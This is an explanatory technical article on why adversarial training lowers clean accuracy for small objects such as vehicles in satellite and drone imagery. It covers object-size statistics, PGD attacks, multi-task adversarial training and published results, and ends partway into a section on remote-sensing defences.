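# Why adversarial training erodes detection of small objects in overhead imagery

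## Small targets, object detectors and adversarial training

Object detection means finding every object of certain kinds in an image and drawing a labelled box around each one. People use detectors on overhead imagery, taken looking down from satellites, aircraft and drones, for tasks such as counting vehicles, monitoring traffic and searching for people at sea.

Like other neural networks, an object detector can be fooled by small changes to an image's pixel values. Someone who knows the network can choose changes, often too small for a person to notice, that make the detector miss objects it had found before, mislabel them, or report objects that do not exist. In adversarial training, the best-established defence, engineers train the detector on images they have altered in this way. The detector then keeps some of its accuracy under attack but loses some of its accuracy on unaltered images,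 known as clean accuracy. In overhead imagery, this loss adds to the existing difficulty of detecting objects that cover very few pixels.

### From metres to pixels

The satellite images in xView, a large public dataset, have a ground sample distance (the length of ground that one pixel covers) of 0.3 m, according to *Cross-Layer Feature Pyramid Transformer for Small Object Detection in Aerial Images* (2024). At that resolution, a car measuring 4.5 m by 1.8 m spans 15 by 6 pixels, or 90 pixels in all. COCO, the benchmark of everyday photographs on which researchers compare most detectors, classifies objects by box area. According to *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?* (2026), an object is small below 32×32 pixels (1,024 pixels), medium from there to 96×96, and large above that. The car's area is less than a tenth of COCO's upper limit for small objects.

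An object's pixel count falls with the square of the ground sample distance, because its length and width in pixels both shrink as that distance grows. At 0.5 m per pixel, the same car covers about 32 pixels. It would leave the small class only at about 9 cm per pixel. Drones can capture images that detailed, but xView imagery is much coarser.

Aircraft and vessels vary far more in size, and whether one counts as small depends on the sensor as much as on the target. A light aircraft 8 m long with an 11 m wingspan covers about 27×37 pixels at 0.3 m per pixel, just inside the small class. An airliner of 38 m by 36 m covers some 15,000 pixels at that resolution and counts as large, but it becomes small once each pixel covers more than about 1.2 m. A fishing boat of 12 m by 4 m has about 530 pixels at 0.3 m. A cargo ship of 200 m by 30 m counts as large at 0.3 m, but at 10 m per pixel it covers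 20×3 pixels, fewer than the car has at 0.3 m. These dimensions are round figures for illustration.

A bounding box can also overstate an object's size. Most detectors draw boxes with sides parallel to the edges of the image, but vehicles seen from above point in every direction. A car parked at 45 degrees needs a box of roughly 15×15 pixels, or about 220 pixels in total, and the car still fills only 90 of them.

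Datasets report size as a single number, the square root of the box's area, so the car at 0.3 m has a size of 9.5 pixels. The table below gives the means and standard deviations of object sizes that Xu, Wang and colleagues calculated for overhead datasets in *Detecting tiny objects in aerial images* (2022). The COCO row, included for comparison, comes from *Scale Match for Tiny Person Detection* (2019).

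| Dataset | Images | Mean object size (pixels) | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | everyday photographs | 99.5 | 107.5 |
| DIOR | overhead, 0.5 to 30 m per pixel | 65.7 | 91.8 |
| DOTA, version 1.0 | overhead | 55.3 | 63.1 |
| VisDrone | drone | 35.8 | 32.8 |
| xView | satellite, 0.3 m per pixel | 34.9 | 39.9 |
| DOTA, version 1.5 | overhead | 34.0 | 47.8 |
| AI-TOD-v2 | crops from other overhead datasets | 12.7 | 5.6 |

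The means don't show how many objects are small. In most rows the spread is about as large as the mean or larger, because a few very large objects pull the average up. VisDrone's mean is above 32 pixels, yet *DroneScan-YOLO* (2026) reports that 68% of the dataset's objects occupy fewer than 32×32 pixels. *Dot Distance for Tiny Object Detection in Aerial Images* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2021) puts 67.8% of DOTA's objects and 79.0% of DIOR's above 16 pixels, so about a third of the objects in DOTA and a fifth of those in DIOR are 16 pixels or smaller. The xView mean of 34.9 is more than three times the size of a car at the same resolution, so larger objects among its 60 categories must account for much of it. DIOR's mean is even harder to interpret because the dataset's resolution ranges from 0.5 to 30 m, according to *RS-TinyNet* (2025), and at 30 m a car covers a fraction of one pixel.

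AI-TOD is the dataset that comes closest to the problem of tiny vehicles. *Towards Large-Scale Small Object Detection* (2022) describes it as a collection of 800×800 crops from DIOR, DOTA, VisDrone, xView and an Airbus ship dataset, so results on AI-TOD are not independent of results on those datasets. In the relabelled second version, 86% of objects measure less than 16 pixels and only 1.8% reach 32 pixels. Xu and colleagues (2022) count about 662,000 vehicles among its 753,000 objects, compared with some 37,000 ships and fewer than 1,700 aircraft, so evidence from AI-TOD is mostly about cars and trucks.

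The definition of "small" varies between datasets. In AI-TOD, small objects measure 16 to 32 pixels, and those below that range are classed as "tiny" or "very tiny". *DOTA* (2017) measures only the height of the box and counts anything from 10 to 50 pixels as small. Using that looser measure, *Object Detection in Aerial Images* (2021) classes 57% of the objects in DOTA's first version as small, 79% in version 1.5 and 77% in version 2.0, compared with 43% in COCO. Small-object scores from AI-TOD and COCO experiments therefore describe different sets of objects, even when the column headings match.

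### From pixels to boxes

A detector takes an image and outputs a list of objects. In *Towards Adversarially Robust Object Detection*, Zhang and Wang (2019) represent each entry by a set of probabilities over the classes, including background, and a box given by its position, width and height.

Most of a detector's computation happens in the backbone, the part of the network that turns the image into features. Engineers usually start with a backbone already trained to classify photographs from a large collection such as ImageNet, add the parts specific to detection, and fine-tune the whole network on images with labelled boxes (Li, Chen and Hu, 2023, *On the Importance of Backbone to the Adversarial Robustness of Object Detectors*).

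The backbone produces feature maps, grids in which each cell summarises a patch of the image. The stride of a map is the number of image pixels between neighbouring cells. The stride grows through the layers, commonly to 32, and each cell draws on more of the scene. A large stride suits large objects, such as a bus photographed from the pavement, but a car of 15×6 pixels is less than half a cell long at stride 32. Even at stride 8, the finest map in the widely used YOLO detectors, the car is less than two cells long and less than one cell wide.

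The standard way to detect small objects is to use a feature pyramid, which keeps maps at several resolutions and feeds information from the coarse maps into the fine ones. Each cell in a fine map then carries some of the context computed by the deeper layers. The detector finds small objects on the finest map and large objects on the coarser ones.

The detector produces two outputs from the pyramid, one for the class and one for the box. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness and Adversarial Training Strategies for Object Detection* (Winter, Martini and colleagues, 2026) divides detectors by how they produce them. A one-stage detector such as SSD or YOLO predicts classes and boxes in a single pass. A two-stage detector such as Faster R-CNN first proposes regions that may hold an object, then classifies and adjusts them. Both kinds tend to produce several overlapping boxes for one object, so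 a final filter, non-maximum suppression, keeps the most confident box and drops the rest.

Input size also matters. Zhang and Wang shrank their images to 300×300 pixels for most of their detectors. VisDrone images are around 2,000 pixels wide, so shrinking one to 300 would reduce a van 30 pixels across to between four and five pixels. Cutting a large scene into tiles, as in AI-TOD, avoids this.

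### How a box earns its score

Detectors are scored by comparing each predicted box with the true one using intersection over union (IoU), which is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. IoU ranges from 0 for boxes that don't overlap to 1 for identical boxes. A prediction counts as correct if it has the right class and its IoU reaches a threshold, often 0.5.

This test is severe for small boxes. In *A Normalized Gaussian Wasserstein Distance for Tiny Object Detection*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2021) slid one square box diagonally across another of the same size. With boxes of 36×36 pixels, a shift of one pixel right and one down reduced the IoU to 0.90, and a shift of four pixels in each direction reduced it to 0.65. With boxes of 6×6 pixels, the same shifts reduced it to 0.53 and 0.06. For the 15×6 car, an error of one pixel in each direction reduces the IoU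 to 0.64, and an error of two pixels, or 60 cm on the ground, reduces it to 0.41. At a threshold of 0.5, the second prediction counts as wrong even though the detector has found the car.

Average precision (AP) measures a detector's performance over a whole test set. For each class, the evaluator ranks all detections by confidence and goes down the list, tracking precision (the share of detections so far that are correct) and recall (the share of true objects found so far). AP is the area under the curve of precision against recall, here on a scale of 0 to 100. The overall score is the mean across classes, so AI-TOD-v2's few aircraft count for as much as its hundreds of thousands of vehicles.

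The older PASCAL VOC benchmark, also a set of everyday photographs, uses a single IoU threshold of 0.5. COCO averages the score over ten thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, and also gives separate scores for small, medium and large objects (AP_S, AP_M and AP_L), as *A Survey of Deep Learning-based Object Detection* (2019) explains. The car whose box is one pixel out in each direction passes only three of those ten thresholds. Small objects therefore score low on COCO's measure even before any attack or retraining.

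### The attack

The attacks relevant here make small changes across the whole image, including both objects and background. Patch attacks, which put a conspicuous pattern in one part of the scene, are a separate family. The perturbation budget, ε, is the most that the attacker may change any one pixel. With pixel values from 0 to 255, a common choice is ε = 8, or about 3% of the range. Zhang and Wang chose it because it was large enough to test a defence while the image still resembled the original, though they found the changes noticeable. A much smaller budget is enough to break an undefended detector. With ε = 2, theirs fell from about 72 AP to about 4 on PASCAL VOC.

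To find a damaging change within the budget, an attacker needs the training loss, the number that measures how far the detector's output lies from the truth. Training lowers it by adjusting the network's weights. The attacker leaves the weights alone and raises it by adjusting the pixels. The usual method is projected gradient descent (PGD), which, despite its name, climbs:

1. Start with a perturbation δ that is zero or a random pattern within the budget.
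2. Run the detector on the altered image x + δ and compute the loss.
3. Work backwards through the network to find, for every pixel, whether raising or lowering its value would increase the loss. This is the gradient; PGD keeps only its sign.
4. Move every pixel by a fixed step α in the direction that increases the loss.
5. Pull back any pixel that has gone beyond ±ε, and return to step 2.

In symbols, one round is

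$$\delta_{t+1} = \mathrm{clip}_{\epsilon}\big(\delta_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_{\delta_t} \mathcal{L})\big)$$

With ε = 8 and α = 2, a pixel that starts at 100 can reach 108 after four rounds. Later rounds cannot push it higher, but they can lower it if the gradient flips sign as neighbouring pixels change.

Robust accuracy, the accuracy that survives an attack within a set budget ε, always depends on how strong the attack is. The attack's step size has determined whether a published defence held up. Earlier work on detectors had used a step equal to the whole budget, but Li and colleagues tried ε/10, ε/4, ε/2 and ε, and found ε/4 the most damaging. They ran 20 rounds at ε/4 against a defence named AARD, whose developers had claimed 41.5 AP under an attack on classification. It scored 0.7 AP, while an undefended detector of the same type scored 1.3.

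### Training against the attack

Adversarial training puts this attack inside the training loop. For each batch of images, the engineer's program first looks for the worst perturbation it can find within the budget and then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the perturbed images. The result is a minimum over a maximum:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big)\Big]$$

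Here θ stands for the weights, f for the detector, and y for the true labels. The bar notation under the maximum means that no single pixel may change by more than ε, and the expectation is an average over the training images. Clean images do not appear in this formula, so a detector trained exactly this way never trains on the kind of image it will process in normal use.

For a classifier, the loss has one part. A detector must get two things right for each of the K objects in an image, and its loss is a sum:

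$$\mathcal{L}_{d} = \sum_{i=1}^{K} \ell_{\mathrm{cls}}(\hat{y}_i, y_i) + \sum_{i=1}^{K} \ell_{\mathrm{box}}(\hat{b}_i, b_i)$$

A detector's training loss adds a term that penalises a wrong class to one that penalises a misplaced box. Some detectors add a third term for whether a candidate box holds any object. The simplest adversarial training for a detector runs the attack on this sum. Neither the class term nor the box term has an upper limit, as *Class-Aware Robust Adversarial Training for Object Detection* (2021) points out, so one of them can grow until it dominates the attack.

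Zhang and Wang had already found a related problem in 2019. They computed the gradients of the classification and box losses separately and compared them pixel by pixel. The gradients differed in magnitude and often in direction, so a change that worsened the class prediction could improve the box. An attack on the summed loss is therefore a compromise between the two. Because both outputs depend on the same backbone, attacking either loss alone also damaged the other output.

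Their method, multi-task-domain training (MTD), creates two attacked images and trains on one of them. Both attacks start from the same random point within the budget. One takes a single step of size ε that raises the classification loss, and the other takes a single step that raises the box loss. MTD then computes the total loss, both terms together, on each image and updates the weights using the image with the higher total. *Robust and Accurate Object Detection via Adversarial Learning* (2021) uses the same rule, also to keep the gradients from working against each other. Li and colleagues write MTD differently, as a maximum taken separately for each object. The original algorithm chooses once per image, so the objects that contribute most to the loss presumably determine which attack all the others train against.

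On PASCAL VOC, with an SSD detector and a budget of 8, Zhang and Wang reported these scores at an IoU threshold of 0.5:

| Training | Clean images | Attack on classification | Attack on boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 72.1 | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| Adversarial, attack on the summed loss | 38.7 | 18.3 | 27.2 |
| Adversarial, MTD | 48.0 | 29.1 | 31.9 |

MTD's apparent advantage over attacking the summed loss did not hold up when Li and colleagues repeated the comparison with their stronger attack. Their SSD detector scored 55.3 on clean images and 19.6 under an attack on classification when they trained it with MTD, and 54.8 and 20.7 when they trained it with attacks on the summed loss. Results for Faster R-CNN were similar. The disagreement may come partly from the starting point, since Li and colleagues began with detectors already trained on clean images, while Zhang and Wang trained theirs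 from scratch. In both sets of results, every one of these defended detectors lost about 20 points or more on clean images.

Zhang and Wang also examined their detector's mistakes and listed small objects among the remaining hard cases, while noting that standard detectors struggle with them too. Examples of failure cannot separate the effect of adversarial training from the difficulty small objects pose to any detector. Separating them requires measuring clean accuracy before and after adversarial training, split by object size, and deciding how to express the difference.

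### Points lost and share lost

Absolute loss is the fall in AP in points, and relative loss is that fall as a share of the starting AP. Suppose, with invented numbers, that adversarial training takes a detector's AP from 60 to 45 on large objects and from 20 to 12 on small ones. Large objects have the greater absolute loss (15 points against 8), but small objects have the greater relative loss (40% against 25%). Measurements on ordinary photographs show the same reversal.

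Both measures can mislead. Absolute loss can't exceed the starting score, which is low for tiny targets. In tests by Wang and colleagues, a standard Faster R-CNN scored 11.1 AP on AI-TOD. If adversarial training destroyed that detector's ability completely, the absolute loss would be 11.1 points, still less than the loss for large objects in the invented example, where detection remained quite usable. The relative loss would be 100%. But relative loss can exaggerate small changes near zero. A drop from 2 AP to 1 is a 50% loss, yet it may be no more than the difference between two training runs.

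## Accuracy by object size on ordinary photographs

Li and colleagues trained three detectors on COCO, with and without adversarial training, and scored them separately on small, medium and large objects. This allows a before-and-after comparison, which Zhang and Wang's failure cases did not, although the COCO photographs show everyday scenes rather than overhead views.

### Three detectors, two recipes

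The detectors predict boxes in different ways. Faster R-CNN works in two stages. FCOS works in one, with each cell of a feature map predicting a class and the distances from that cell to the four sides of a box. DN-DETR is a transformer that outputs a set of boxes directly, without non-maximum suppression. Faster R-CNN and FCOS use a feature pyramid, while DN-DETR uses features at a single scale.

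Li and colleagues compared standard training with two forms of adversarial training. They tested the resulting models with 20 rounds of PGD at ε = 4, half the perturbation budget that Zhang and Wang used on PASCAL VOC.

The better recipe starts from a backbone adversarially pre-trained on ImageNet, instead of the usual one trained on clean ImageNet photographs. This backbone already resists small pixel changes when detector training begins. Li and colleagues then fine-tune the whole detector with "free" adversarial training, which takes less compute than the standard loop because one backward pass supplies the gradients for both the weights and the perturbation.

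*PBCAT* (2025), a later defence against printed patches and other physical attacks, also starts from an adversarially pre-trained backbone and treats this pre-training as necessary for success. It notes that current YOLO detectors have custom backbones, for which nobody has published adversarially trained weights. Anyone who wants to apply the method to a YOLO-based drone detector would have to run adversarial training on ImageNet first.

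### The loss on clean images

With the better recipe, Faster R-CNN's clean accuracy changed as follows. AP here is COCO's average over ten IoU thresholds.

| Faster R-CNN, clean COCO images | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP after standard training | 24.3 | 44.1 | 52.6 |
| AP after adversarial training | 15.0 | 32.4 | 40.7 |
| Absolute loss (points) | 9.3 | 11.7 | 11.9 |
| Relative loss | 38% | 27% | 23% |

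Small objects lost the fewest AP points but the largest share of their original AP. The detector's score on small objects fell from 46% of its score on large ones before adversarial training to 37% afterwards. If small objects had lost the same share as medium ones, their AP would have ended near 17.9 instead of 15.0. If they had lost the same number of points as medium ones, it would have ended at 12.6. The actual figure is almost midway between the two, so the loss was neither a constant share nor a constant number of points across object sizes.

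Which object size is worst affected depends on the denominator. Relative to the detector's original shortfall, 100 minus AP, the loss was 12% for small objects, 21% for medium and 25% for large, so large objects fared worst. The odds, AP divided by (100 minus AP), are a compromise because they respond to changes at both ends of the scale. They fell by 45% for small objects, 39% for medium and 38% for large. AP is not a probability, so this is only a rough check, but it suggests that small objects' low starting score explains some, but not all, of the gap between their 38% relative loss in AP and the 23% loss for large objects.

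None of these measures shows which kind of mistake caused the loss. AP_S falls when the detector misses a small object, gives it the wrong class, ranks a false alarm above it or draws its box too loosely. Because the score averages over overlap thresholds as strict as 0.95, a detector could find every object it found before and still score lower if its boxes fit less closely.

### What pre-training and the backbone can explain

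The gap in relative loss appears in the better recipe, so starting from a robust backbone does not remove it. Adversarial pre-training might contribute to the gap, because ImageNet photographs mostly show one object that fills much of the frame. A backbone that learns robustness from them learns it on large objects, and fine-tuning on COCO then has to extend that robustness to objects a few dozen pixels wide. Testing this conjecture would require adversarially pre-training a second backbone on photographs with the objects shrunk and everything else unchanged.

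Li and colleagues also trained their detectors with ConvNeXt-T, a more recent convolutional backbone, in place of ResNet-50. A stronger backbone can raise AP at every object size because all the predictions use its features, so a higher AP_S after adversarial training would not by itself show that ConvNeXt-T had reduced the loss of accuracy on small objects. Measuring that loss requires comparing the adversarially trained ConvNeXt-T detector with the same detector after standard training. Comparing it with a standard ResNet-50 detector would mix the gain from the architecture with the loss from adversarial training.

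*SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) covers a much wider set of 61 detectors, and its results suggest that architecture alone does little for robustness. Under attacks of up to 20 rounds at ε = 8, convolutional and transformer backbones were about equally robust, with transformers marginally ahead. This does not contradict Li and colleagues' emphasis on the backbone, because their case rests on how the backbone was trained rather than its type, and the benchmark's main comparison uses publicly available detectors rather than a controlled adversarial recipe.

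### A detector without a feature pyramid

The feature pyramid is an obvious possible cause of any loss that depends on object size, because it sends small and large objects to different maps. If adversarial training damaged the finest map more than the others, accuracy would fall most for small objects. DN-DETR provides a partial test because, in Li and colleagues' experiment, it does not separate objects by size in this way. It still loses a similar share of its small-object accuracy as detectors with a pyramid do.

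The effect therefore does not require a feature pyramid. The comparison does not rule out the pyramid as a cause in detectors that have one, because different causes can produce losses of similar size. A pyramid detector might lose small objects because its finest map relies on shallow layers that adversarial training alters most, while a single-scale detector might lose them because its one map is coarse and each small object covers only about one cell to begin with.

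DN-DETR also differs from Faster R-CNN in more than its feature maps. It matches predictions to objects differently, has a different training loss, and uses attention to pass information between distant parts of the image. Any of these could offset or add to the effect of having a single scale. A cleaner test would train one detector four times, with and without the pyramid and with and without adversarial training, and compare the relative drops in accuracy.

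Zhang and Wang suggested in 2019 that better detector architectures might be needed for the small objects their robust models still missed. Li and colleagues have since tried three quite different designs. DN-DETR's results were similar to those of the pyramid detectors, so there is little reason to expect that switching to another standard design will solve the problem.

### What survives an attack

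Object size also affects how much accuracy the adversarially trained detector keeps under attack, though how strongly depends on the attack's target. The first two rows below give the detector's AP under attack as a share of its clean AP. The last two give it as a share of the standard detector's clean AP, calculated by multiplying the shares in the first two rows by the share of clean AP kept after adversarial training.

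| Faster R-CNN, better recipe, ε = 4 | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of its own clean AP kept, attack on classification | 37% | 46% | 55% |
| Share of its own clean AP kept, attack on boxes | 65% | 66% | 68% |
| Share of the standard detector's clean AP kept, attack on classification | 23% | 34% | 43% |
| Share of the standard detector's clean AP kept, attack on boxes | 40% | 48% | 53% |

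Under the attack on classification, AP is roughly 5.6 points on small objects, 15 on medium and 22 on large. Under the attack on boxes, it is about 10, 21 and 28.

The near-equality under the box attack is surprising. A one-pixel shift lowers IoU far more for a small object than for a large one, so an attack on box positions should produce a larger gap between sizes than an attack on classes. This may be because Faster R-CNN predicts its corrections as fractions of the proposed box's width and height. An attack that shifts the output by a tenth then moves a 20-pixel box by two pixels and a 200-pixel box by twenty, which lowers IoU equally. If so, the result might not hold for a detector that predicts distances in pixels.

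Attacks reduce accuracy more on small objects than on larger ones, and the extra loss comes from misclassification. Background is one of the classes, so an attack on classification can make a detector miss an object altogether.

Adversarial training lowers accuracy on clean images by 38% for small objects and 23% for large ones. The box attack lowers accuracy by 35% for small objects and 32% for large ones, so its effect depends less on object size. In this respect, the loss from adversarial training is more like the loss from the classification attack. That would fit a detector that has become less able to recognise small objects, rather than one that only places their boxes less exactly, but the resemblance between two patterns is weak evidence about their causes.

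### Size and attacks on undefended detectors

Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks in Object Detection*, tested whether small objects are more fragile even without adversarial training. They perturbed the 5,000 COCO validation images and recorded the fall in AP by object size for a range of detectors with ordinary training. They computed the perturbations on a small group of detectors, with a budget of 10, and then showed the same altered images to all the others. Attacks transferred from one network to another are usually weaker than those computed on the target itself.

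The figures below are relative losses under perturbations that Nguyen and colleagues computed on Faster R-CNN with a ResNet-50 backbone and YOLOv3 with a Darknet-53 backbone. The first two rows therefore show detectors used to create the attack.

| Detector and backbone | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, ResNet-50 | 37.3% | 27.3% | 27.7% |
| YOLOv3, Darknet-53 | 20.8% | 17.7% | 22.4% |
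| Faster R-CNN, ResNet-101 | 27.2% | 16.9% | 13.5% |
| FCOS, ResNet-101 | 25.8% | 16.1% | 14.2% |
| DETR, ResNet-50 | 28.0% | 17.6% | 17.5% |
| RTMDet-X | 18.9% | 8.5% | 5.6% |
| GLIP, Swin-L | 13.0% | 5.3% | 3.2% |
| Grounding DINO, Swin-B | 11.9% | 5.5% | 1.5% |

Nguyen and colleagues list 23 detectors under three sets of perturbations, and small objects lost the largest share of their accuracy in 66 of the 69 comparisons. The three exceptions are all YOLOv3 models. DETR, the single-scale ancestor of DN-DETR, has results close to those of the pyramid detectors in the table, making it a second case in which the effect of size persisted without a pyramid.

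The gap between small and large objects narrows when the attack targets the detector directly. FCOS with a ResNet-50 backbone lost 20.8% on small objects and 11.1% on large ones when the perturbations were created without it. When Nguyen and colleagues added it to the group of detectors they attacked directly, it lost 30.6% and 30.1%. The advantage of large objects therefore seems to depend largely on the perturbation being poorly matched to the detector. A size gap measured with transferred attacks may overstate the gap that an attacker who knows the detector would produce.

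Random noise with the same perturbation budget also lowered Grounding DINO's overall AP at an IoU of 0.5 by 2.5%, against 4.1% for the attack. For the most resistant detectors, then, more than half the overall loss could reflect a general sensitivity to degraded images rather than the attack specifically. *Robust Onion* (2026) supports this with tests of ordinary image corruption on open-vocabulary detectors, which find objects from a text description. Those detectors, too, were more robust on objects of at least 96×96 pixels than on objects of 32×32 or less.

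So small objects are more vulnerable to perturbations even before adversarial training. During that training, the detector learns from images in which the perturbations have probably damaged small objects most. Nguyen and colleagues' measurements cannot show whether this unequal damage causes the unequal loss of accuracy on clean images, because the detectors they measured never trained on perturbed images.

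### Does robustness follow clean accuracy?

Li and colleagues interpret their size results to mean that a detector's robustness at each object size follows its clean accuracy at that size. On this view, the detector does badly on small objects under attack because it already detects them poorly on clean images, and a remedy that raised clean AP_S would also raise robust AP_S.

Clean AP and attacked AP both rise from small to medium to large objects, as expected. But matching the order of three size classes is a very weak test, since anything that improves with object size would pass it.

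On a stricter version of this reading, AP under attack would be proportional to clean AP, so objects of every size would keep the same share of their clean AP. The shares are close under the box attack, at 65%, 66% and 68%, but not under the classification attack. If small objects had kept 55% under that attack, as large ones did, their AP would have been about 8.3 instead of 5.6. Clean accuracy may explain part of this difference, but small objects have some further disadvantage that a proportional rule doesn't account for.

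YOLOv3 with Darknet-53 does not fit the idea well. Like other COCO detectors, it is less accurate on small objects than on large ones, yet under two of Nguyen and colleagues' three sets of perturbations it lost a larger share of its accuracy on large objects. They used YOLOv3 to help create both of those sets, but that cannot fully explain this result, because they also used Faster R-CNN with ResNet-50 to help create two of the three sets, and it still lost the largest share on small objects.

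Comparisons between whole detectors give mixed results. Nguyen and colleagues found that detectors with higher clean scores, such as DETR and GLIP, tended to be more robust. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* reports at most a weak link between clean accuracy and accuracy under attack, and concludes that there is no reliable one. Its attacks were computed against each detector individually, with a perturbation budget large enough to bring most undefended detectors close to zero. A correlation is hard to detect when nearly every score is close to zero, so this result is weaker evidence against a link than the number of detectors suggests.

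Whether higher clean accuracy helps under attack can also depend on the attack's strength. *LipSSD* (2026) compares two versions of the SSD detector that limit how much a change in the input can alter the output. One version, SLipSSD, is more accurate on clean images but loses more accuracy under attack. At low perturbation budgets, it is sometimes still the more accurate of the two because it started higher. At the larger budget, the other version is more accurate under every attack. If something similar holds between size classes, raising clean AP_S would help against weak perturbations and help less against strong ones.

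Separating the effect of size from that of clean accuracy requires objects that are large but hard to detect, such as those in difficult categories where the detector has a clean AP of about 15. One could then check whether these objects keep 37% of that AP under the classification attack, as small objects do, or closer to 55%. Size may be only part of the explanation, since *Robust Onion* found that robustness to image corruption varied between categories and that the average size of a category's objects only moderately explained the variation.

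### How far the figures reach

All the figures for adversarially trained detectors in this comparison come from one dataset and one perturbation budget, so they do not show whether the 38% loss on small objects would shrink at ε = 2 or grow at ε = 8, or whether it would change faster than the loss on large objects.

Li and colleagues' tables include no repeated runs, so the normal variation between two trainings of the same detector is unknown. The difference in absolute loss between medium objects (11.7 points) and large objects (11.9) is therefore too small to interpret. The larger relative loss on small objects is less likely to be due to chance. The AP_S of 15.0 would have to be nearly three points higher for the relative loss to match that of medium objects, and chance differences between COCO training runs are usually well below that. Repeating the runs would take a long time. *PBCAT*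 reports that training with Li and colleagues' method takes 34 hours for Faster R-CNN, 26 for FCOS and 32 for DN-DETR.

Object size in COCO is also correlated with crowding. Small objects often appear in groups, such as parked cars or people in a stadium, while a large object may be the only one in the photograph. *Robust Onion* found that robustness to image corruption began to fall once an image contained more than three objects and levelled off at around ten. Some of the apparent effect of object size in COCO may therefore come from the number of objects in the image. Overhead images would be at a disadvantage on both counts, because their objects are small and a single image can contain dozens or hundreds of vehicles.

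The small objects in COCO are also large by the standards of overhead imagery, and resizing widens the difference. *PBCAT*, which builds on Li and colleagues' recipe, enlarges COCO training images until the shorter side is 800 pixels. This multiplies lengths in a typical 640×480 photograph by 1.67, so an object at the upper limit of the small class reaches the network at about 53×53 pixels. The same rule leaves an 800×800 overhead tile unchanged, so a car with a size of 9.5 pixels at 0.3 m per pixel would reach the network at less than a fifth of the COCO object's size.

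## Adversarial training tested on aerial and satellite images

Researchers have adversarially trained detectors on ships, aircraft and vehicles seen from above, but no known study compares scores before and after the training separately for small, medium and large objects, as Li and colleagues did on COCO. The published evidence consists of averages over all classes, some scores for single classes, and one comparison of datasets whose targets differ in size.

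Wang, Lau and colleagues (2026) say in *ARMOR* that the viability of defences in aerial imagery is understudied. Most of the adversarial training results for detectors come from three datasets, HRSC, UCAS-AOD and DIOR. Other datasets have smaller objects. DIOR's average object, for example, is about five times the size of AI-TOD-v2's.

Work on DOTA has mostly compared ordinary detectors. Mei, Lian and colleagues (2023), in *A Comprehensive Study on the Robustness of Image Classification and Object Detection*, ranked them on clean images, under noise and simulated weather, and under several patch attacks. YOLOv5 and YOLOv3 were the top two on clean images and under all seven kinds of noise and weather, but neither made the top five when the patch was beside the target rather than on it. Accuracy on clean overhead images therefore predicted resistance to noise much better than resistance to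 that attack. For infrared images from the air, Chen and Chu, in *Adversarial Defense in Aerial Detection*, report that Edwards and Rawat achieved some improvement through adversarial training, but Chen and Chu give no scores.

### A defence designed for overhead images

A group that designed a defence for overhead images in 2023 reported the most detailed scores. They used an SSD detector, attacked it with 20 rounds of PGD at ε = 8, and measured AP at an IoU threshold of 0.5. For training, they chose attacked images by the same rule as MTD but also included clean images, which basic adversarial training does not.

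Clean and attacked images pull a network's weights in different directions, and the group blamed this conflict for the loss of clean accuracy. They made the early layers' filters depend on the input, so that clean and attacked images pass through somewhat different filters. A decoder is trained to rebuild the clean image from the resulting features, and an extra loss term penalises the detector when its predictions for the rebuilt image differ from those for the original.

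HRSC contains 2,976 ships in images with a ground sample distance of 0.4 to 2 m. The group used it to compare their design with RobustDet, an earlier defence for ordinary photographs that also adapts its filters to the input. RobustDet scored 81.0 AP on clean images and 10.9 to 13.5 under four attacks. The new design scored about 83 on clean images, close to an undefended SSD, and 15.4 to 19.5 under attack.

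The defended detector lost almost no clean accuracy in finding ships, but it also gained little robustness. The new design kept only 19% to 23% of its clean AP under attack. In Li and colleagues' tests on PASCAL VOC, an SSD trained with MTD kept about 35% under an attack on classification, and its clean score was far lower. A defence that adds little robustness usually has little effect on clean accuracy. To find out whether adversarial training reduces clean accuracy more or less on overhead images than on photographs, researchers would have to compare detectors that are about equally robust.

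On HRSC, the group reported that the extra loss term raised accuracy by 35.87% under one attack and lowered it by 2.95% on clean images. The increase must be relative, from about 14.3 AP, because the final score under that attack was only 19.5 AP. If the drop on clean images is relative too, it is about 2.5 points, so the term added roughly two points under attack for each point it lost on clean images.

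The HRSC results are weak evidence about small objects in any case, because a 100 m ship spans between 50 and 250 pixels in the original images. UCAS-AOD is more relevant because it includes vehicles as well as aircraft. On that dataset, the attack reduced a standard SSD to 1.4 AP, and the new design scored up to 4.3 points more than RobustDet under attack. The group noted that accuracy was worse for vehicles than for aircraft, and that the attacks left several overlapping boxes around closely parked cars. However, vehicles may well have scored lower before the adversarial training, so their lower score afterwards does not show that they lost more accuracy.

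On DIOR, the new design beat RobustDet by 1.3 to 1.6 points under attack, compared with 4.5 to 5.9 points on HRSC. On clean images, it led by a little over two points on both datasets. The group reported poor accuracy for some small objects and said that small targets with few training examples remain difficult for adversarial training. That could explain the smaller advantage under attack on DIOR, but so could the dataset's 20 classes and much more varied scenes, since HRSC covers only ships.

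### What DIOR's average can hide

Ci, Liu and colleagues (2025) also use DIOR to test a more recent defence in *Multi-task class-aware adversarial training for remote sensing object detection robustness*. They jointly attack the detector's predicted class, its box and its confidence that the box contains an object. They also weight the training loss to balance robustness across classes. They report substantial gains in mean AP under PGD on both DIOR and PASCAL VOC, with high accuracy on clean data.

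A detector can have a high mean AP on clean DIOR images despite a severe loss on small objects. The mean gives each of the 20 classes equal weight, and vehicles and ships are only two of them. If adversarial training cut AP by 20 points for both and left the other 18 classes unchanged, the mean would fall by just two points.

Balancing the classes could protect vehicles as a group, but it might not protect the smallest ones. A detector could find more lorries 40 pixels long, miss more cars 12 pixels long, and still have the same AP for vehicles. DIOR supplies a box for every object, so anyone with the trained detectors could sort the test results by object area without new labelling.

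### New places and smaller targets

In *Demotivate Adversarial Defense in Remote Sensing*, Chan-Hon-Tong, Lenczner and Plyer (2021), of the French aerospace research laboratory ONERA, argued that attackers pose no real threat to most mapping work. They tried adversarial training to find out whether training on attacked images would help a network cope with places it had never seen.

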